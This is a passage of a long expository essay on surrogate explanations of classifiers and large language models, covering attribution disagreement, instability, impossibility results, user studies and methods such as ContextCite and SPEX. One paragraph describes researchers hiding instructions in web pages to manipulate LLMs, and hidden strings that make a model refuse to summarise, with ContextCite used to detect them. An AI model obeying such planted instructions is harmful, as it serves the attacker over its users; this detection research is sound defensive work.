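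Agreement doesn't show that an explanation is right, either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but notes that methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give A's savings almost no weight, although A would lose the loan without those savings.

### How practitioners choose

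In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 other people, about half from industry and half from universities, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient × input in only 7.0% of its pairs. Their most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that one explanation better matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data (23%).

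Choosing an explanation by intuition seems to me the most worrying of these, because it favours ones that make the classifier look reasonable. Someone looking for hidden faults needs to take surprising explanations seriously.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents either used ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements in their own work or didn't know how to resolve them. This figure comes from only the 14 people who said they had encountered the problem. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring fidelity. Measuring fidelity is the best of the three answers, but it still requires choosing which inputs to measure it on. People can also deliberately make a surrogate misrepresent a classifier.

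*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier partly so that different explanation methods agree about it. This could help someone who is free to choose the classifier, but it can't help explain one that already exists.

*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree, without changing the classifier. It attributes disagreement to how methods replace missing features and how they handle interactions between features. For example, if the score of loan applicants with ample savings depends almost entirely on income, features hardly interact in that region. Methods that divide the effect of interactions differently then give nearly the same explanation.

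*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and asks researchers to report the assumptions behind their weights. For applicant B, this would mean stating that the 0.25 for savings is relative to someone who earns 10,000 and has no savings. This small addition would clear up the apparent contradiction with the gradient.

### The same method, run twice

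Because LIME samples randomly, two runs on the same input can also give different explanations. Applicant A is an extreme example. The loan classifier treats A's income and savings symmetrically, so with the baseline used earlier, both features have exactly the same true weight. In any single run, chance decides which feature gets a slightly larger estimated weight. Using more copies makes the gap between the estimates smaller but doesn't make their order more reproducible.

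*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own comparison. But SHAP values also vary between runs, because programs usually fill in missing features from a random sample of records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated explanations can look stable by measures based on the size of the weights even while the top-ranked features keep changing. Replacing the random records with a few cluster averages reduces the variation between runs, but the explanations can then differ greatly from those based on the full data.

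This problem is worse for trees, because every later question depends on the earlier ones. For example, the loan tree's two possible first questions are equally good if we ignore the rounded corner of the boundary, so the program's choice between them depends on the random sample. If an applicant's income and savings are both too low, the explanation is then "income too low" with one tree and "savings too low" with the other.

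Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, draw samples until the choice of each question in the tree is statistically reproducible. At each point, their program creates new cases by adding noise to real ones and has the classifier label them. It then compares the Gini impurity of the best question so far with that of every other candidate.

The measured difference between two questions varies from sample to sample. With many cases, it approximately follows a normal distribution whose spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size. This lets the program estimate the probability that a fresh sample would favour a given rival. It adds these probabilities over all the rivals. If the total is above a chosen limit, it draws more cases, and it estimates how many it needs from

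n′ = n × (Z_limit / Z_now)²

where Z_now and Z_limit are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the current probability and the limit. Suppose 1,000 cases leave a 30% chance that the choice would change, and the limit is 10%. The Z values are 0.52 and 1.28, so the program needs about 6,000 cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether decision trees approximating the same random forest agree. They trained the forest on simulated data and grew 100 five-level trees for each of three sample limits. The trees had many different structures when each question was chosen using at most 10,000 cases, but all 100 had the same structure when the limit was a million. Fidelity was about 95% and hardly improved with more cases, so measuring it would not have shown that the structure of the smaller-sample trees was partly due to chance.

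Their more practical example used an 88-question survey for severe depression, answered by 836 patients. The tree needs at most five questions per patient and agrees with the random forest about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 generated cases per question, only 86 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree. TREPAN's minimum of 1,000 cases per question looks very small by comparison.

The two possible first questions of the idealised loan tree are exactly tied, so the test can't separate them however large the sample is. The program eventually reaches its limit and picks whichever is ahead. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated the method 100 times on breast cancer data and found no stable structure. The paper suggests that the instability comes from choosing questions one after another, because each choice adds to the chance that the trees will differ.

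Zhou and colleagues also keep the classifier fixed. But if a bank retrains its classifier, the explanation can change even when the decision doesn't. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, and 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the three most important features. The disagreement may reflect a real difference between the models, so a better explanation method wouldn't necessarily remove it.

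*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking that always places one feature above another can both reflect each model and stay the same across equally good models. Two such features carry almost the same information, so one model can rely more on the first while an equally good model relies more on the second.

### What complete attributions can't reveal

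Even perfectly stable weights may not help a person answer their question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the classifier's score and the average baseline score. Linear here means that if the classifier just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the weight it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

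For example, two banks might each score applicants only on their savings. An applicant with 2,000 in savings scores 0.5 at both, and the baseline is someone with no savings.

| Savings | Score at the first bank | Score at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Completeness requires the weight for savings to be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 at both banks, but saving more would help the applicant at the first bank and hurt them at the second. The weight is the same because it depends on the baseline's score, and the baseline is so far from 2,000 that we can't tell from it how the score changes near 2,000.

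The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. First, the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the classifier comes from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any such behaviour near the case and any weight, the class contains a classifier with both.

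Suppose someone uses the weights to judge whether a score rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer for every classifier whose score rises, and q the same for every classifier whose score falls. The theorem implies

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same limit applies to judging whether a feature affects the classifier's output at all, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

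This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce classifiers like the second bank's, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tables and three sets of images. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the score on average, and whether the network was sensitive to the feature, within a tenth of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with continuous noise sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

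The theorem shows how little we can infer from a single method's weights. It would hold even if everyone used the same method, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is mistaken in citing it as proof that methods must disagree. The theorem also doesn't make Shapley values wrong as a way to divide up the difference from the baseline.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear classifiers, whose behaviour the usual methods recover. It also doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete but reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change matters. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly finds that common local explanations become informative if the user can assume the classifier is simple or robust. For a black box, the user needs separate evidence for that assumption.

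The most direct solution is to query the classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if its score can't change too abruptly, enough random queries near the case will detect almost any sizeable effect. They consider a score that changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and look for changes of more than 1% in the score when inputs move by up to 5%. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five queries. For ten features that may act together, about 20,000 queries are needed for a chance of over 90%.

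## Do the approximations help people predict or correct a classifier?

Running even five queries requires access to the classifier, which a rejected applicant doesn't have. Applicants usually see only the explanation, and so do many loan officers who have to decide whether to follow a classifier's recommendation. What they learn from the explanation depends on both its fidelity and how they read it.

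Researchers can measure whether an approximation helps by asking people to predict the classifier's outputs. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person is given an input and its output, and predicts how a change to the input would affect the output. If people do better with the approximation than without it, they have learned something about the classifier.

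Suppose a bank tells people that applicant A's income and savings have Shapley values of 0.5 each, and asks them what would happen if A had no savings. Many would subtract 0.5 from A's score and expect a borderline case. People shown the two-question tree instead would correctly predict a rejection. Asking both groups how much they liked or trusted their explanation wouldn't reveal this difference.

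### Predictions and ratings

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to fix several flaws in earlier prediction tests. Some studies had asked people to predict the classifier's outputs for the same cases they saw explained, which is too easy with LIME because its explanation includes the surrogate's own prediction. Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on others, or on altered versions of the explained ones. They also tested everyone before and after the explanations, and chose the cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them and guessing the true label wouldn't work.

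The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students' predictions were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added.

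| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors (rules that nearly guarantee the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar typical example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edits that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 9 points. But the table contains ten comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect, at least one would show a result this strong by chance about 13% of the time.

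One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail. The network classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but the output changed to negative when Hase and Bansal replaced three words. LIME had given those words weights below 0.04, so readers could not have predicted the change from the explanation. This is probably because LIME measures the effect of deleting words, while the test replaced them.

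The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. LIME got the highest rating for film reviews, where it added only one point of accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, although they couldn't rule out a modest link. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) similarly reports that people given explanations of an automated agent did not perform best with the format they preferred. They liked decision trees less than maps of important features and took longer to use them, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with the trees.

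### Weights or trees

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people understand weights or rules better. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that the answer depends on the data. They trained one small neural network to separate good wines from poor ones and another to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each using six features. They approximated both networks with global linear models and global decision trees. The 340 participants completed 27,600 trials with weights, a tree or both.

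Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where they didn't. This fits the earlier loan examples, where sums suited linear models and combined requirements suited trees. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, so they can't show that linearity was the reason.

Trees were also harder to remember. When people had to predict the network's output without the explanation in front of them, their accuracy fell significantly for trees but not for weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations, and their comments suggest a reason. Some students with weights ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction of each feature's effect. Students with a tree had to recall every cut-off on the path, and one used 0.56 instead of 0.72.

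*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a clear advantage for trees. Participants had to work out a model's output by hand, then say what it would be after a small change to the input. They worked with the models themselves rather than surrogates, and the models used two to five artificial features. The table covers the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

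| Model | Original output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model for yes/no outputs) | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network with three hidden units | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. The instructions made logistic regression harder than necessary. After adding up the weighted features, people had to put the total into a formula with an exponent and check whether the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so they could have skipped the formula. The students given weights in the wine and mushroom study only had to judge whether the total was positive. The experiment by Slack and colleagues is better evidence that long calculations cause mistakes than that people can't understand weights. Trees had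 the same problem, since accuracy fell as the number of steps increased.

Bastani and colleagues showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two surrogates for the random forest that predicted diabetes risk. One was their extracted tree, which had 31 nodes, and the other was a rule list, in which the first rule that fits a patient decides the output. The students answered five questions about each, such as which patients a programme against smoking should target. They did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the list. The biggest reported gap was on a question about which parts of the surrogate matter for a certain group of patients, which 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the rule list. A reader applying a rule in the middle of a list has to remember that none of the earlier rules fits.

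These questions test whether people can read the surrogate, not whether they can predict the classifier, so Bastani and colleagues checked four of the correct answers against the forest. All four answers from the tree were also true of the forest, as were three of the four from the rule list. In a second comparison, about the program that balances a pole on a cart, the difference between the tree and a set of rules wasn't significant. No group was given a linear model, and none went without an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much the tree helped.

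Better fidelity doesn't necessarily lead to better predictions either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, using explanations that resembled feature weights and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Not every drop in correctness made their predictions worse. A more flexible surrogate that matches the classifier slightly better may therefore not help its readers, especially if it is harder to read.

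A rejected applicant has a different task, which is to find a change that would reverse the decision. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested something close to this by asking people to change the network's output by altering one feature. People were worse at this than at predicting outputs. Some repeated a change they had used on an earlier case, which was the least effective strategy. Participants completed about 80 trials each on average, whereas an applicant gets one letter and no practice. For applicants, it would probably be safer if the bank found a suitable change itself.

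### Finding faults

The approximations have helped most when people used them to look for faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues took the classifier that had learned to recognise atheist newsgroup posts by words like "Posting" and trained a second version with many such words removed by hand. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

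Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations of both classifiers' predictions for up to six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They ran four versions of the experiment with 100 workers each. In all four, most workers picked the better classifier. Workers did best when the explanations came from LIME and a program had chosen posts that together covered many important words.

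Other workers then improved the original classifier. They read explanations for ten posts and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use, which required no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifier was much more accurate on the websites.

The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier for wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning first saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

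Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of this large change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no group did so without explanations. Reliance on snow is also a fault that highlighted patches can show. In the paper, LIME switched patches off by making them grey. Its current default, which fills each patch with its average colour, might have hidden the classifier's use of snow.

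A surrogate can be much less accurate when it is used to find such faults than when it is used to predict outputs, because a large weight on snow is worth investigating whatever its exact size. Developers can confirm the suspicion by testing the classifier on huskies in snow. This approach works less well for faults that look reasonable. A bank's developers wouldn't be surprised to see a large weight on income, even if the classifier used income badly.

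### Deciding when to overrule the classifier

Professionals who use a classifier's advice need to know when to ignore it. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of people making yes/no decisions. People who got AI advice with an explanation did better than people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who got the advice alone by only 0.09, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

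Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from how they assigned people to groups or excluded them from the analysis. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between feature weights, counterfactuals and similar examples. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, also concludes that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while factors related to the explanation had little effect.

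Haag left out studies in which people predict the model's output, so these results don't contradict the gains in prediction tests. A person can predict exactly what a classifier will output without knowing whether that output is correct.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some workers saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. The weights shown were the model's own, so fidelity was perfect.

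In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, and people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model were worst, so showing more of a model can make it harder to understand. But people who saw the two-feature model's weights didn't follow its advice on ordinary apartments more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the advice.

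The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see exactly how the model worked, including this weight, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples have also often increased reliance on AI predictions, including incorrect ones.

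One reply is that the weights were presented badly. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of showing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. These results are a good reason to warn people about unusual cases, but a program can do that without explaining the model.

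Another reply is that people need training. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI told participants the correct answers as they went along. None of the studies compared groups with and without this feedback, so its effect remains uncertain. In the first two apartment experiments, people saw the real prices of ten ordinary apartments as feedback before the test, but those who could see the model's weights still corrected its price for the three-bathroom apartment too little. Training would probably have to include cases that the model gets badly wrong.

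Experienced professionals might also do better without special training. An estate agent would be more likely than an online worker to notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts may behave differently from the people they tested.

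## Do these methods work on large language models?

The apartment model had at most eight features, while a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can take in thousands of words. An LLM is a neural network that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To write a response, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

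Fitting a surrogate to a large language model is harder. A prompt of 98 sentences has 2^98 on/off combinations, about 3 × 10²⁹, and every query requires running a large network. The model also outputs text, whereas linear models and trees approximate numbers. Researchers therefore have to choose a score to approximate and a unit of text to switch on and off.

### Choosing a score and a unit

The most common score is based on the probability that the LLM would write the same response again. If the response consists of the tokens r₁ to rₙ, this probability is

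p(response | prompt) = p(r₁ | prompt) × p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Researchers switch off parts of the prompt and recompute the probability of the original response. They usually use the logarithm of this probability, which turns multiplication into addition. In the loan classifier, with income 1 and savings 0 as applicant A's baseline, the logarithm of the score is about 0 with both features on, −8 with one on and −16 with both off. A linear model that gives each feature a weight of 8 matches all four combinations, although no linear model could match the scores themselves. However, the fit now gives the gap between −16 and −8 as much importance as the gap between −8 and 0, even though the bank rejects the applicant at both −16 and −8.

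The score also depends on the response's exact wording. If deleting a sentence makes the LLM give the same answer in different words, the probability of the original response still falls. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) mentions measuring the similarity between texts as an alternative. Users of a closed LLM may not be able to see any probabilities. They could study an open LLM instead, but the typical pair of models that Chlenski and colleagues compared agreed only moderately on which sentences mattered.

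Researchers can assign weights to words, sentences or whole documents. Larger units mean fewer combinations to test, but a sentence's weight doesn't show which word in it mattered. Deleting single words often produces broken text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has another LLM write fluent variants instead, and reports scores 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's on a measure of how well an explanation picks out the important words. Deleting whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but can change what the other sentences mean. If a text introduces John, then Charlie, and then mentions where "he" likes to travel, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

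### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear surrogate to find out which sentences of a text led an LLM to a particular response. Suppose the LLM answers a question about a Wikipedia article. ContextCite makes copies of the article in which each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted. For each copy, it computes the probability p of the original answer and converts it to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. It then fits a linear model to the logits with the Lasso. Each sentence's weight estimates how much that sentence raises the logit.

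In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results. The Lasso can estimate them closely if most are zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of sentences usually had much effect on a given statement. If k of d sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly with k × log d, so a much longer text needs only slightly more copies. Explaining a response this way still takes 32 times as much computation as writing it.

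ContextCite was tested on two small LLMs, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The tasks were answering questions about Wikipedia articles, answering questions that require several documents, and summarising news. One test deleted the one, three or five sentences with the largest weights and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. The other deleted random sentences and checked whether the surrogate ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on gradients, on the network's internal attention weights, on similarity between texts, and on deleting one sentence at a time. It also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP did.

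The first test is more important for most users because they usually want to know about the complete text, and a text with up to five sentences deleted is still close to it. The surrogate is fitted to texts with large gaps, because about 95% of the copies of a 98-sentence text lack between 39 and 59 sentences.

ContextCite can also rank single words instead of sentences, but these rankings were less accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a response may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

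Repeated information in a text can mislead a linear approximation even when its features are whole sentences. Suppose any one of five sentences is enough for the LLM to give its answer. Deleting one then matters only if the other four are already missing, which happens in one copy out of 16 if each sentence is deleted at random from half the copies. The linear model therefore gives each sentence about a sixteenth of the full effect, and a reader could conclude that the answer hardly depends on the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few copies to check the fit.

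A low weight can also mean that the LLM had already learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tried to use the weights from ContextCite and other methods to tell whether an LLM had taken information from the text or from its training. The results were no better than chance, although ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions better than the other methods did.

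As with classifiers of photographs and newsgroup posts, the surrogate is most convincing when used to find faults. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page to manipulate an LLM that reads it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wrote 20 such attacks on Phi-3-mini, and ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the largest weight in 90% of them. For Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks generated by a program. The researchers also hid strings of characters in articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. For one article about a town, ContextCite instead gave the largest weight to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini also refused to summarise that article without the attack, so the surrogate had probably found the real cause.

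### SPEX and interactions between words

A film review might contain the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". If a linear surrogate gives "never" and "fails" one positive weight each, it wrongly suggests that each word is praise on its own. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find combinations like this one. They write the score as

f(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

where S is the set of units that are on, the sum runs over all sets T of units, and |S ∩ T| is the number of units in T that are on. Each number F(T), called a Fourier coefficient, measures the effect of one combination. The table shows the coefficients for four simple rules with two features.

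| Rule | Each feature alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are on | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 if at least one is on | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Half a point for each | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one is on | 0 | −0.5 |

A negative coefficient for a single feature means that switching it on raises the score on average. The first three rules have identical Shapley values but different coefficients for the pair.

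With n units there are 2ⁿ coefficients, but SPEX assumes only a few are large. It chooses which units to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. Changing the masks flips each coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which units it involves, so SPEX can identify a large coefficient from its pattern.

The table compares the R² of SPEX and LIME on random masks. DistilBERT, a small language model, rated the film reviews, and an LLM with 3 billion parameters answered the questions.

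| Task | Units per text | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Questions about several documents | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions about several documents | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions that require counting or sorting | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 |

SPEX did better throughout, but it needed between about 16,000 and 39,000 queries per text. The perfect score for short reviews is unsurprising, because an 11-word review has only 2,048 combinations of masked and unmasked words. For longer texts, SPEX did not explain a quarter to a half of the variation. Shapley values, which aren't designed to predict the effects of masking, did far worse, with an R² of −6.77 for reviews of 256 to 511 words.

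Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. They asked the LLM whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. They used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the score. SPEX found a harmful interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which fits their suggestion that the LLM was recalling the original puzzle.

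A smaller Llama model made the same mistake. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever could cause physical strain. The warning is another reason not to pull the lever, so it should have helped. But when the sentence was deleted to test the explanation directly, the share of correct answers rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to reduce the number of queries. They had noticed that when a combination of words has a large coefficient, the same combination with one word removed usually does too. In two tasks, this held for more than 80% of the smaller combinations. Tree-growing programs are good at finding such patterns because they add one question at a time.

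ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt, records the LLM's score each time, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Gradient boosting adds together the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before it. That is too many trees for a person to read, so ProxySPEX converts them into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit.

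The conversion starts at the leaves, where the only coefficient is the leaf's value, and works upwards. If a set of units has the coefficient a in the "off" branch of a question and b in the "on" branch, its new coefficient is (a + b)/2, and the set with the question's own unit added gets (a − b)/2. In the two-question loan tree, the savings question leads to 0 or 1, which gives a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of −0.5 for savings. The income question combines these with a branch that is always 0, which gives a constant of 0.25 and coefficients of −0.25 for income, −0.25 for savings and +0.25 for the pair. These values match the table for a rule that requires both.

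Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso, the type of linear model that ContextCite uses, giving both the same number of queries, between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n. For 100 sentences, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, while SPEX needs about 20,000. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the scores roughly 15% to 25% better than the Lasso, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The Lasso stopped improving with more queries, which suggests that it was missing interactions. The experiments on two of the datasets used Llama models, though the main text and the appendix name different versions.

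The method grows its trees greedily, so it does worse when a combination matters but its parts don't matter on their own, as in the last row of the table of coefficients.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees but calculate the interactions from them much faster. Their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, some of them with text. It can also use the sampled scores to estimate and correct for what the trees missed. For interactions among k of an input's n units, the noise in this correction grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries. With 100 sentences and groups of three, the correction would need far more than 10,000 queries, so they recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units.

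The more faithful explanations are still hard to read. Butler and colleagues and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the same criticism of SPEX. A user who only wants to know which sentences to check would probably do better with ContextCite, which uses 32 queries, than with a list of 200 coefficients.

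### One task instead of one prompt

ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX each fit a surrogate that explains a single score for a single prompt. If the user changes the question, the method has to fit a new surrogate. Other researchers fit one surrogate to an LLM's behaviour on a whole task, which requires describing every input with the same features.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extracted decision trees from four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in blanks, to look for gender bias. Every sentence had the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the class was whether the model put "he" or "she" in the blank. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 22 on/off features and 360 possible sentences.

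The trees split mainly on occupation. Half of the most common rules linked nurses to "she". Most of the others linked industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he", and a few linked fashion designers and dancers to "she". These results agree with an earlier study that extracted rules from the same models by another method.

Ozaki and colleagues chose their sample sizes so that, with 90% confidence, a tree would disagree with the model on at most 20% of sentences. This guarantee assumes that some tree of the permitted size matches the model perfectly, and it is loose for such a small task. Five of their 16 settings required more than 360 samples, so querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and left no uncertainty.

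The trees are good evidence of bias in these sentences, but they can't show how the models treat teachers or engineers, or whether the bias persists in a longer text that describes the person. They also record only which pronoun is more likely, so a slight preference looks the same as a near certainty.

More recent studies apply the same idea to other tasks. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits surrogates to LLMs' predictions of medical risk and reports biases and inaccuracies. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses regression to estimate how including each prompt component affects an LLM's performance. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), random forests that used measured features of essays reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in a language model's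 grades. Simpler summaries of the features fitted less well. The forests were too complex to read, so the researchers explained them with SHAP. Those explanations can't account for the remaining 5% to 19% of the variation.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) imitated LLMs used as ordinary classifiers, for example to detect spam or toxic comments. They trained a small LLM for each task, then translated its intermediate values into words from its vocabulary. Each word is a feature, which is on if the word is among the strongest at some point while the LLM reads the text. The word doesn't have to appear in the text. For example, one negative review switched on "worse" and "amazing", although it contained neither.

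A linear model with 16 of these internal features matched the classifier's decisions 88.8% of the time on average across six yes/no tasks. On the five tasks with enough data for the comparison, it reached 91.6%, while a linear model with 32 words from the text reached 74.6%. However, computing the internal features requires access to the network, and a reader can't check them against the text.

The surrogate matched the classifiers much less often on the 281 test cases that they got wrong. It matched only 66.2% of those decisions, while guessing would match half. Gao and colleagues also refitted the weights to the true labels, keeping the same features. The new model matched the classifiers 88.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as the original surrogate. The surrogate may therefore match the classifiers largely because both usually give the correct answer.

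## Is an approximation of a classifier an explanation of its decisions?

If a surrogate matches a classifier mainly because both usually give the correct answer, it explains little about why the classifier made any particular decision. Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate that resembled the classifier more closely would explain its decisions. The dispute is over what "explanation" means and whether people can learn something true from a partly false model.

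### Surrogates as scientific models

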